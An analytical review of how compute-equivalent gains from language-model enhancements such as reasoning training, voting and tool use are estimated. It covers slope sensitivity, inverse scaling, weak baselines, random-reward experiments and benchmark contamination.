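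xAI's Grok 4 may have been the first prominent model for which the two stages were similar in size. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the company used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for it as for Grok 3. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes this training as being at "pretraining scale", on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That phrase could refer to the size of the cluster rather than the total compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million in all, but it had to rely on vague statements from xAI and doesn't divide the total between the stages.

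A compute-equivalent gain shrinks when the one-time compute for further training is counted too. If that training takes 10% as much compute as pretraining, a gain of 10 falls to 9.1. At Composer 2.5's ratio, it falls to 1.5, and a developer would need a gain above 6.7 to do better than by spending all the compute on pretraining. Cursor didn't face that choice because it could download the pretrained model.

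When reasoning training was new, it saved far more in pretraining than it cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that, until about 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In its illustration, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training achieve the same performance as $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training. Pretraining cost falls by a factor of 10 and total training cost by a factor of 9.2. Epoch AI expected this advantage to shrink once post-training made up so much of the budget that tripling it would nearly triple the total.

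Hardware efficiency is one of two complications that make the shares in the table hard to compare. During reinforcement learning, GPUs spend much of their time generating text, which uses less of their capacity than training does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining uses 15–35% of a GPU's maximum speed. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Taking the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning costs two to seven times as much as one in pretraining. Reinforcement learning that uses 10% as many FLOP as pretraining could therefore cost 20–70% as much money.

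The boundary between the stages has also become less clear. Developers now often add a "midtraining" stage, in which the model still predicts text, but the text prepares it for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning in the 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's midtraining, and they count that stage as part of pretraining. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI also uses records of earlier reinforcement learning runs in midtraining. The shares in the table may therefore leave out some of the preparation for reasoning.

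### People, task environments and failed experiments

The 2023 survey doesn't estimate the cost of human labor, which has grown along with reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel describe more than 35 companies that sell environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices. A copy of a website, such as a food delivery site, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, three hundred would cost $6 million, far more than the labels for the step-level verifier, but OpenAI can reuse the copies to train later models.

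Doctors, lawyers, accountants and other professionals also write tasks, solutions and grading rules, usually on contracts of at least three months. Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers of such work, earned more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024. That is nearly three times the roughly $500 million that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on final training runs that year, but it came from many customers.

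Programs can create some tasks without much human work. SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each project, and automated tests filtered out changes that didn't fix a demonstrable failure. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the changes. DeepSeek likewise generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2. The method doesn't extend easily to laboratory science. A model can attempt a programming task 64 times for very little money, but one biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours.

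Failed and exploratory runs are probably the largest omission. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs, including both pretraining and post-training, with companies' total spending on compute for research and development:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
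| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, model-written data, basic research and models the companies never released. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of its final training cost comes from a rough estimate for one video model. Excluding video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

Denain and Wu can't separate experiments on pretraining from experiments on post-training. Including experiments would leave the ratio between the stages unchanged if both needed them in the same proportion, but post-training probably needs proportionally more. Ettinger and colleagues say they had to run each post-training stage several times because the theory is less developed. They also give an unusually detailed timetable for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of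 1,024 GPUs. The post-training period included four fine-tuning runs with different settings, long evaluations, and at least a day of reinforcement learning lost to technical problems, but not the development of the method, which the team did on smaller models.

A company that copies a published method avoids most of this exploration, so the cost of the final run is a reasonable estimate of what it spends on the enhancement. That estimate can be too low by a factor of ten for the company that invented the method.

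### Enhancements that remain cheap

Better prompts, majority voting and ready-made scaffolds still need no further training, although voting and some scaffolds multiply the compute used for each answer. Training a model on a dataset like Toolformer's to use a calculator or search engine would take an even smaller share of pretraining compute than it did in 2023.

Fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning examples also takes little compute. Training the s1 model on 1,000 examples used about 7 GPU-hours, or roughly $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. A short run of reinforcement learning adds little more. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning a model of about 7 billion parameters on 46,000 examples took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and 50 steps of reinforcement learning took another 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The total is about 0.015% of the compute needed to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter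 Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens.

These low costs depend on starting with a model that already has most of the necessary ability and, for the reasoning datasets, usually on having a stronger model write the examples. Davidson and colleagues were concerned that cheap enhancements would let people other than the developer improve a released model's abilities, including dangerous ones, and suggested that developers leave a safety margin for this when they test a model. The small fine-tuning runs of 2025 and 2026 support leaving such a margin, although few organizations could afford reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4.

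## Why the same enhancement is worth 1 on one task and 1,000 on another

Most of the very large gains come from tests on which extra pretraining barely raised the score. A compute-equivalent gain depends on how much the enhancement improves the score and how much extra compute would have. If extra compute would have helped only a little, an ordinary improvement can look enormous.

### The slope formula

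Suppose that an unenhanced model's score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in training compute. If an enhancement adds Δ points, an unenhanced model needs Δ/b tenfold increases to catch up, so

gain = 10^(Δ/b)

An enhancement that adds nothing has a gain of 1, whatever the slope b. A gain of 1,000 requires an improvement of 45 points if b is 15, but only 6 points if b is 2. The table shows the gain for three improvements at each of three slopes.

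| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Improvement of 5 points | 8 points | 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | ~160 |
| 2 | ~320 | 10,000 | ~320,000 |

The outer columns also show the estimates when the true improvement is 8 points and the measurement is off by 3 in either direction. On the steepest curve, the estimate stays between 2 and 5.4, but with b at 5 it ranges from 10 to about 160. An error of 3 points is ordinary, since a score near 50% on a test with 300 questions has a standard error of about that size. Errors in the slope also change the estimate. With an improvement of 8 points, the gain is 100 if b is 4 and about 22 if b is 6.

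On the GSM8K word problems, majority voting raised LaMDA's score by 10.6 points, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a compute gain of 1.7. On the MATH competition problems, voting raised the score of Google's Minerva by a similar amount, about 11 points, but increased Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the compute gain from 1,700 to 1,200,000, a factor of about 700. The factors differ because the GSM8K conversion assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 47 points, while the MATH conversion assumes it adds 4.

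### Minerva beyond the end of the curve

The slope of 4 points per tenfold increase in compute comes from the three PaLM models, which scored 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8% on MATH. Minerva's further training raised the smallest model's score by 12.6 points. At that slope, the same gain would take 10^(12.6/4), or about 1,400, times as much training compute, which is close to the 1,700 that Davidson and colleagues got from their own fit.

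Comparing pairs of models gives only a bound of 67. The rest of the 1,700 estimate comes from extrapolating to a model with 25 times the training compute of the largest PaLM. The 1,200,000 estimate requires extending the line to about 18,000 times the largest PaLM's compute, or roughly 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is more than 2,000 times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4.

Nothing in the three scores shows that the line stays straight that far. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve instead, rising slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near the top. An S-curve through the smallest and largest PaLM's scores misses the middle one by less than a point, but it gives very different gains:

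| Enhancement of the smallest PaLM | Pair comparison | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on scientific text | >67 | 1,700 | ~230 |
| The same, plus majority voting | >67 | 1,200,000 | ~1,200 |

The S-curve figures are no more reliable, since they also extrapolate far beyond the largest model. But choosing between two plausible curves changes the second result by a factor of 1,000. Davidson and colleagues themselves suspected that the straight line was the problem.

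Their summary table nevertheless lists the gain with voting as "> 2000" on two mathematics tests. No pair of PaLM models could produce a bound above 67, so this figure must also be an extrapolation from the fitted line, not the measured minimum that the ">" implies. It probably comes from the 2,400 they calculated for undergraduate science problems.

### When larger models don't score higher

The survey's gains of more than 130 for InstructGPT and more than 220 for WebGPT come from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the plain 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered 31.2% of the questions truthfully, and the 175-billion-parameter version answered 28.4% truthfully. Researchers call this kind of decline with size inverse scaling. One possible reason is that larger models learn more of the misconceptions in their training text.

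The slope is then about −1.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the formula no longer gives a meaningful result. An enhancement that added 5 points would have a gain of about 0.0002, as though a better score required less compute. Lifland and colleagues warn that the gain could even be infinite if the score kept falling with size.

Pair comparison hides the problem because it still gives a reasonable-looking number. When scores stay flat or fall as models get larger, a slight improvement is enough for an enhanced model to beat every unenhanced one, including the largest. The "gain" is then the ratio of the largest unenhanced model's size to that of the smallest enhanced model. If OpenAI had also trained a GPT-3 ten times larger that scored no higher, the bounds would have been more than 1,300 and more than 2,200, with no change to InstructGPT or WebGPT.

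The stricter measure counts only answers that are both true and informative. On this measure, GPT-3's score did rise with size in the InstructGPT results, from 19.3% to 25.1%, or about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in size. InstructGPT's training raised the small model's score by 9.2 points, which gives a gain of about 2,400. If that improvement were one point larger, the gain would be about 5,600, and if it were one point smaller, about 1,000. The WebGPT comparison can't be used for this estimate because GPT-3's score did not rise with size there.

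One could have caught these cases by checking, before using a pair, that the larger unenhanced model clearly beats the smaller unenhanced one. Davidson and colleagues suggest identifying such cases by experiment and then correcting or excluding them.

When the curve is flat because extra pretraining doesn't help with a task, an enhancement that does help may be the only practical way to improve. Lifland and colleagues suggest that this could be true of abilities that language models inherently lack at current scale, perhaps including mathematics and long-term planning, while enhancements can add only a little to translation or summarization. A gain of 1,000 then correctly indicates that scaling is a poor substitute for the enhancement, but it is little evidence of how good the enhanced model is.

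### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

No score can exceed 100%, so every curve must flatten as it approaches the top. A straight line ignores this and makes gains there too small. An S-curve allows for it, but makes them extremely sensitive to small differences in score. On Lifland and colleagues' HumanEval curve, where a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2, the same 8 points have very different values:

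| Improvement | Gain on the HumanEval curve |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 29 |
| 46% to 54% | 1.9 |
| 80% to 88% | 3.3 |
| 90% to 98% | 29 |
| 91% to 99% | 91 |

Going from 98% to 99% would be worth a factor of 4 in training compute, although it means solving fewer than two more of the 164 problems. The estimate is even less reliable if a few problems have wrong answer keys, because the real ceiling is then below 100% and the true curve near it is flatter than the fitted one. Multiple-choice tests have a similar limitation at the bottom of the scale, where guessing sets a floor on scores.

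Epoch AI found the same effect in image classification. An earlier study had measured how much less compute newer models needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Epoch AI calculated that such estimates of algorithmic progress could vary by about a factor of ten depending on whether the target score was easy or hard. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new methods seem to save little. They might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the progress seems to come from the new methods.

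Enhanced language models tend to have scores that are hard for unenhanced models to match, because researchers usually want to show results that unenhanced models haven't reached. Conversions to training compute are most reliable in the middle of the scale, where some larger unenhanced models score below the enhanced model and others score above it.

### Reference models trained on too little data

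The slope also depends on how well the developer trained the reference models. For example, Google undertrained the largest PaLM model, which made the curve too flat and the estimated gains too large.

The loss formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives a rough estimate of this error. By that formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have reached the largest PaLM's loss with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10²⁴. The smallest PaLM was already close to optimal, so if both models had been trained optimally, the compute ratio between them would be about 19 rather than 67. Every bound of 67 based on this pair therefore falls to about 19. This correction is for text prediction, and it could be larger or smaller for any particular test.

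The bias can also go the other way. Davidson and colleagues note that they would have underestimated the gain if the largest PaLM had been trained optimally and the smallest on too much data. That is closer to current practice. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. If a developer trains a whole family on the same very large corpus, the smallest models benefit least from the last part of it. The size ratio then understates the larger models' advantage, so an enhancement that lets a small model beat a large one is worth more than the ratio suggests.

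### A reference curve that moves

Better pretraining methods raise the score a model reaches with a given amount of compute, which shifts the whole reference curve. Patel and Han measured this shift by training small models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then comparing them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and better model designs to 3.7 times as much. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they would equal roughly 44 times as much compute. Patel and Han caution that better data might matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

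Suppose an enhancement in 2020 let a model match an unenhanced one trained with 20 times as much compute. If pretraining has since become 10 times as efficient on that task, an unenhanced model trained with current methods needs only twice the old model's compute to reach the same score. The figure of 20 was correct, but only for models trained with 2020 methods.

When applied to a new model, the enhancement still has a gain of 20, not 2, if better pretraining shifts the curve without changing its slope and the enhancement adds the same number of points as before. The gain falls if pretraining now supplies some of what the enhancement used to add, as happened when developers began to include large amounts of mathematical text. It can also change because the new curve has a different slope. Telling these cases apart requires a new measurement.

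The shift may have sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, tracks the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

These data show loss by release date, not by training compute, so we can't tell from them how far the curve itself has moved. Some of the fall may come from larger training runs. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break fits the already public knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused compute within a few months. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. He also reports that OpenAI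 admits its sample of code is small.

The size of the shift also depends on the measure used. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) says that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from about 4 to 10 times depending on the fit, and that two indices of benchmark performance show no matching break in trend. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which affects benchmark scores but isn't measured by pretraining loss. A reference curve based on loss could therefore have shifted a lot in 2026 while one based on benchmark scores stayed on its earlier trend.

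Curves fitted to models from several years, like the GPT curve behind the tenfold estimate for reasoning training, mix this shift with the effect of compute. This makes the curves too steep, so they underestimate the gains, which is the opposite of the error from PaLM.

### Discounting to an average task

Lifland and colleagues tried to make the survey's figures more comparable by estimating each enhancement's worth on an "average task". They wanted to know how much more capable a released or stolen model might become as people added enhancements to it, so a gain on one favorable test was of little use. They considered five kinds of benchmark most important: question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding and collections of many tests. They used a deliberately crude rule, counting only a fifth of the measured gain if an enhancement helped with just one of the five.

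| Enhancement | Survey's figures | Lifland and colleagues' average task |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | >3,900 on instructions, none on many tests | 30 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | >26 on SuperGLUE, ~2 on two other tests | 26 |
| LATS agent | >10 on programming, ~400 on multi-step questions | 20 |
| Verifier | >26 | 20 |
| WebGPT | >13 and >220 | 8 |
| Toolformer | >20, >7 and ~1 | 7 |
| Feedback on each step | ~8 | 5 |
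| Self-written puzzles | >22 | 5 |
| Chain of thought | >9 on many tests | 3 |
| AlphaCode's methods | ~6 | 3 |
| Retrieval | >43, lower on others | 2 |

The adjusted figures run from 2 to 30, a far narrower range than the survey's, but they rest on judgment, and the discounts correct for different problems. For WebGPT, replacing the TruthfulQA result with an assumed gain of 20 on question answering lowers the figure from 220 to 20, a factor of 11, and weighting by task type lowers it to 8, a further factor of 2.5. For chain of thought, Lifland and colleagues chose a value between the survey's 9 and the roughly 1.5 measured on less undertrained models. That reduction mainly corrects for the survey's more undertrained reference models, though the tests also differed.

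Lifland and colleagues applied no discount to solved examples, although their notes list two further results above 200 and six between 1 and 2. The geometric mean of all nine, taking the lower bounds at face value, is about 6 rather than 26. They acknowledge that their "average task" is not well defined, and recommend analyzing benchmarks from the field of interest wherever possible.

By the end of the project, they had come to think that the compute-equivalent gain has serious flaws. Besides the problem of flat curves, training compute and enhancements can't realistically substitute for each other on some abilities. A hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access would probably do worse than GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online. Conversely, practically no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

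The measure also becomes ambiguous over long periods. A strict definition, which scales up the old model and changes nothing else, soon produces very high gains because scaling a model 10,000-fold this way would be wasteful. A looser definition would let the developer adjust the training method for the larger scale, but would require deciding which adjustments count as new algorithms.

Lifland and colleagues still see some value in the measure for small, local changes, but they tentatively recommend that future work focus on trends in raw performance. This makes sense for assessing risk, because whether an enhanced model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% or 60% of the time matters more than how much pretraining would have had the same effect. But points on different tests are not comparable. Researchers can avoid choosing between the two approaches by publishing the improvement in points together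 with the unenhanced models' scores at several levels of compute. Readers can then calculate the gain themselves and see how much of it depends on the slope.

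## Weak baselines, contaminated tests and what rechecks found

The scores used to calculate a compute-equivalent gain also depend on which tests a team chose, how it ran them and whether the questions were in the model's training data. Most published gains come from researchers testing their own technique, and several of their choices raise the figure.

### Which comparisons reach publication

Davidson and colleagues relied on published comparisons, so their survey mostly covers tests that suited each technique. Papers may also be more likely to include a larger unenhanced model when the small enhanced model beats it. If the larger model wins, the team can leave it out and report only the improvement at equal size. Such a loss is as informative as a win because it sets an upper bound on the gain. For example, an enhanced model that loses to one trained with 20 times the compute has a gain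 below 20 on that test. Selective reporting removes these upper bounds and leaves the lower ones, and so does the survey's rule of keeping the pair with the highest gain.

Chance makes this worse. Suppose that a small enhanced model would score 50% on an unlimited supply of questions and a large plain model 53%, and that each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the small model has about a 24% chance of outscoring the large one on a single test, but about a 94% chance of outscoring it on at least one of ten. Someone who picks a test that the small model won will report the full ratio of the models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement, although the true gain is smaller.

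A figure such as ">20" is therefore, at best, a lower bound for the most favorable test and pair of models, and it may be too high for an ordinary task. However, comparing pairs of models can also understate the gain, because it rounds the gain down to the nearest available size ratio. The published data don't show which effect is larger.

### Baselines that score too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the developer's own figure or with a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than a properly tested starting model. The likely causes are mundane, such as the wrong prompt format, poor extraction of answers or a tight limit on output length. The comparison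 isn't perfectly fair, since the developer's figures come from prompts with solved examples and some of the trained models were tested without them. Chandak and colleagues reply that training that improves reasoning should at least beat a change to the prompt, which requires no training.

Prompt format and grading can change a model's score as much as an enhancement does. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026). Scores fell by 20 to 28 points when the questions were wrapped in the official chat template, which the base models had not learned to use. Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of automatic graders in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). They cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, each written in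 a different but equivalent form. They also cite evidence that the method of extracting answers can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a baseline that is 10 points too low multiplies the estimated compute gain by 4.6. GPT-3.5's low published score on HumanEval inflated the estimate for LATS in this way.

### Variation between runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine open reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in sampling. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Changing the temperature, which sets how random the output is, also moved scores by up to 15 points. The same model scored up to 8 points differently on different computing clusters, even after averaging over several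 seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

They then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| with reinforcement learning: Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
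| with reinforcement learning: DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| with reinforcement learning: LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| with reinforcement learning: Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| the developer's instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| with reinforcement learning: Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
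| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| fine-tuned on reasoning examples: s1.1 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| fine-tuned on reasoning examples: OpenThinker | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

Most of the reinforcement learning applied to R1-Distill, a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, brought no significant improvement. The Open-RS team had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, those improvements would be equivalent to using about 5 to 10 times as much compute. In the recheck, the three Open-RS models scored only 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than their starting model on AIME 2024, equivalent to at most 1.5 times as much compute.

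Reinforcement learning on base models held up better, although the resulting models mostly scored lower than the developer's own instruction-tuned model. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception, beating the instruction-tuned model on five of six tests. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples written by stronger models improved scores most consistently.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting, because several models improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. LIMR and Oat-Zero fit that description, but DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero gained about as much on one exam as on the other, so overfitting doesn't seem inherent to reinforcement learning. Repeated runs also don't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems. For a model scoring 30%, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 8 points, although comparing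 two models on the same problems cancels some of it.

### Training with random rewards

Of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues criticized, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful for interpreting gains from reasoning training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points after reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

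At the same illustrative slope of 15 points, the random rewards would be worth 27 times the training compute and the correct rewards 87 times. Only the remaining 7.7 points, equivalent to about 3.3 times the compute, depend on the rewards reflecting which answers were right.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the limit is 20%, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token at 0.85 could rise to 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never holds it back. Random updates would then, on balance, strengthen whatever the model already strongly prefers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% with the training. The same training often failed to help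 Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which presumably lack a habit as useful.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. When they removed the limit, random rewards often still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while training with the limit could lower its score. The limit also took effect on at most 0.2% of tokens.

The apparent gains from reinforcement learning largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score Wu and colleagues had measured without the chat template. Much of the training therefore seems to have taught the model to work with the template.

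*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes the idea further. Its prompts contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but random tokens replaced the problem itself, and coin tosses decided the rewards. An OLMo 2 checkpoint trained this way improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out questions. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen. A gain of 48 points from training with neither problems nor correct rewards must come almost entirely from ability the model already had.

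These experiments used fairly small open models, often without instruction tuning. Epoch AI's estimate of about 10 for reasoning training is less likely to have this kind of weak baseline, because it started from finished products such as GPT-4o, which already answered in a usable form.

### Memorized questions

Wu and colleagues argue that another reason random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500 is that its training data included the test problems. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models completed the rest word for word.

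| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva (undergraduate science) | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain without contamination, which probably also explains why LIMR and Oat-Zero, which both started from this model, improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025.

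Wu and colleagues tested rewards without contamination by generating new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and training on the 5-step and 10-step ones. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that the earlier gains from random rewards came from contamination rather than strong mathematical ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates the same hypothesis, that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

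Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also improved the 32-billion-parameter QwQ and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They propose that the effect depends on how strong a model is relative to the problems, because random rewards do less damage when most of its attempts are correct. This would also explain why random rewards failed on long arithmetic, where Qwen makes many errors. Wu and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't clearly separate the two theories.

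The reply also has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. Their formula also implies that random rewards give correct answers zero net credit on average, however strong the model is, so it can explain why training is steadier in a strong model but not why the score rises. The output limit of 8,192 tokens might explain the rise. Many of the Llama's answers may have been too long to finish, in which case training could have raised the score just by shortening them. The Llama started at 65.6%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% for a much smaller model distilled from the same teacher, using a limit four times as high. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to evaluation artifacts.

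Reasoning training with correct rewards can still produce real gains. On the Minerva problems, which Qwen shows almost no sign of having memorized, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Oat-Zero's training raised the score from 17.3% to 34.4%.

Contamination can make the estimated compute-equivalent gain too high if the enhancement helps a model retrieve memorized answers. It can also make the estimate too low if larger models have memorized more of the test, because scores without the enhancement then rise too steeply with model size. Test questions can also leak into the reinforcement learning stage. Researchers had already developed ways to detect contamination from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* is, by its own account, the first systematic study of detecting it from reinforcement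 learning.

### Practice on the same kind of question

A model can gain an advantage on a test without having seen any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the following curve to the models' scores:

score = chance score + a × (log of compute above a threshold) + b × (1 if the model dates from after November 2023, otherwise 0)

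The coefficient b, the newer models' lead at equal training compute, was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the GSM8K word problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the lead was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Older models had improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, which suggests that the newer models had already received similar practice. Some developers openly add instruction data to pretraining, and others choose their pretraining text by how much it improves benchmark scores.

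Changing the question format gave the clearest evidence that newer models' lead came from practice rather than memorization. Newer models had no lead on the ARC science questions or on HellaSwag when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers, but they took a large lead when the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does. Their lead on MMLU vanished when the test no longer listed the options.

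The GSM8K result is more open to interpretation, because solving 600,000 practice problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the test's format. If so, the experiment shows that practice can replace whatever the newer models learned, but what they learned may still have been valuable.

Practice on test-style questions affects the measured gain from an enhancement. Davidson and colleagues' definition assumes that the extra compute goes into additional general pretraining text, not into material for the task. As with mathematical text, tuning adds less to a newer base model that has already had such practice. An older model may gain a lot because it had never answered a multiple-choice question. The older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 10²² FLOP before any tuning, and at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after 64,000 practice examples. By that measure, a small amount of practice was worth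 about a 17-fold increase in training compute.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend training every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. This also makes scaling curves more reliable. After training on 64,000 examples, a straight line against log compute explained 95% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 63%. The method takes extra work and needs suitable data, which doesn't exist for every task.

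### Changing one thing at a time

Controlled experiments change only one thing, so they avoid most of these problems. Researchers don't have to guess a company's training compute or rely on another team's prompt.

A team at the University of Chicago's XLab ran small GPT-2 experiments, which Epoch AI published in 2025. Three changes to the model's design and implementation together gave a gain of about a factor of 3.5, while a change that mainly saves memory gave a factor of about 1, meaning almost no gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied a small Transformer's activation function, normalization, position encoding, learning-rate schedule and optimizer one at a time, and most of the changes were worth less than a factor of 2. Controlled gains for single changes to pretraining are far smaller than most of the survey's figures, but the comparison is indirect because neither team tested any post-training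 enhancement and both measured prediction error rather than success on tasks.

Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments are also limited by their small scale. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude to estimate the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 10²³ FLOP, as Epoch AI points out.

Small experiments could be even more misleading for post-training enhancements. Toolformer's tools mostly began to help at around 775 million parameters, and prompting with worked steps lowered the smallest PaLM model's score on word problems. An experiment on a 29-million-parameter model would have shown no benefit from either technique. Of the experiments on the enhancements themselves, Fang and colleagues' retrieval study comes closest to a controlled test at a useful scale.

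### Grading the evidence

The table grades the main estimates on whether the compared models belong to one family, whether the figure comes from a pair of models or a fitted curve, whether another team has rechecked it, and whether the researchers kept the test questions out of the data used for the enhancement. Methods that need no further training pass the last check automatically, although the pretraining data may still have included the test questions.

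The gains with the best support are mostly below 10x. Other teams' results for chain of thought, retrieval and LATS were well below the survey's headline figures, while those for majority voting agreed with the original estimate. These four cases are too few to calculate a standard discount, especially since researchers are more likely to recheck results that look suspicious. Most of the figures above 20x have had no independent recheck.

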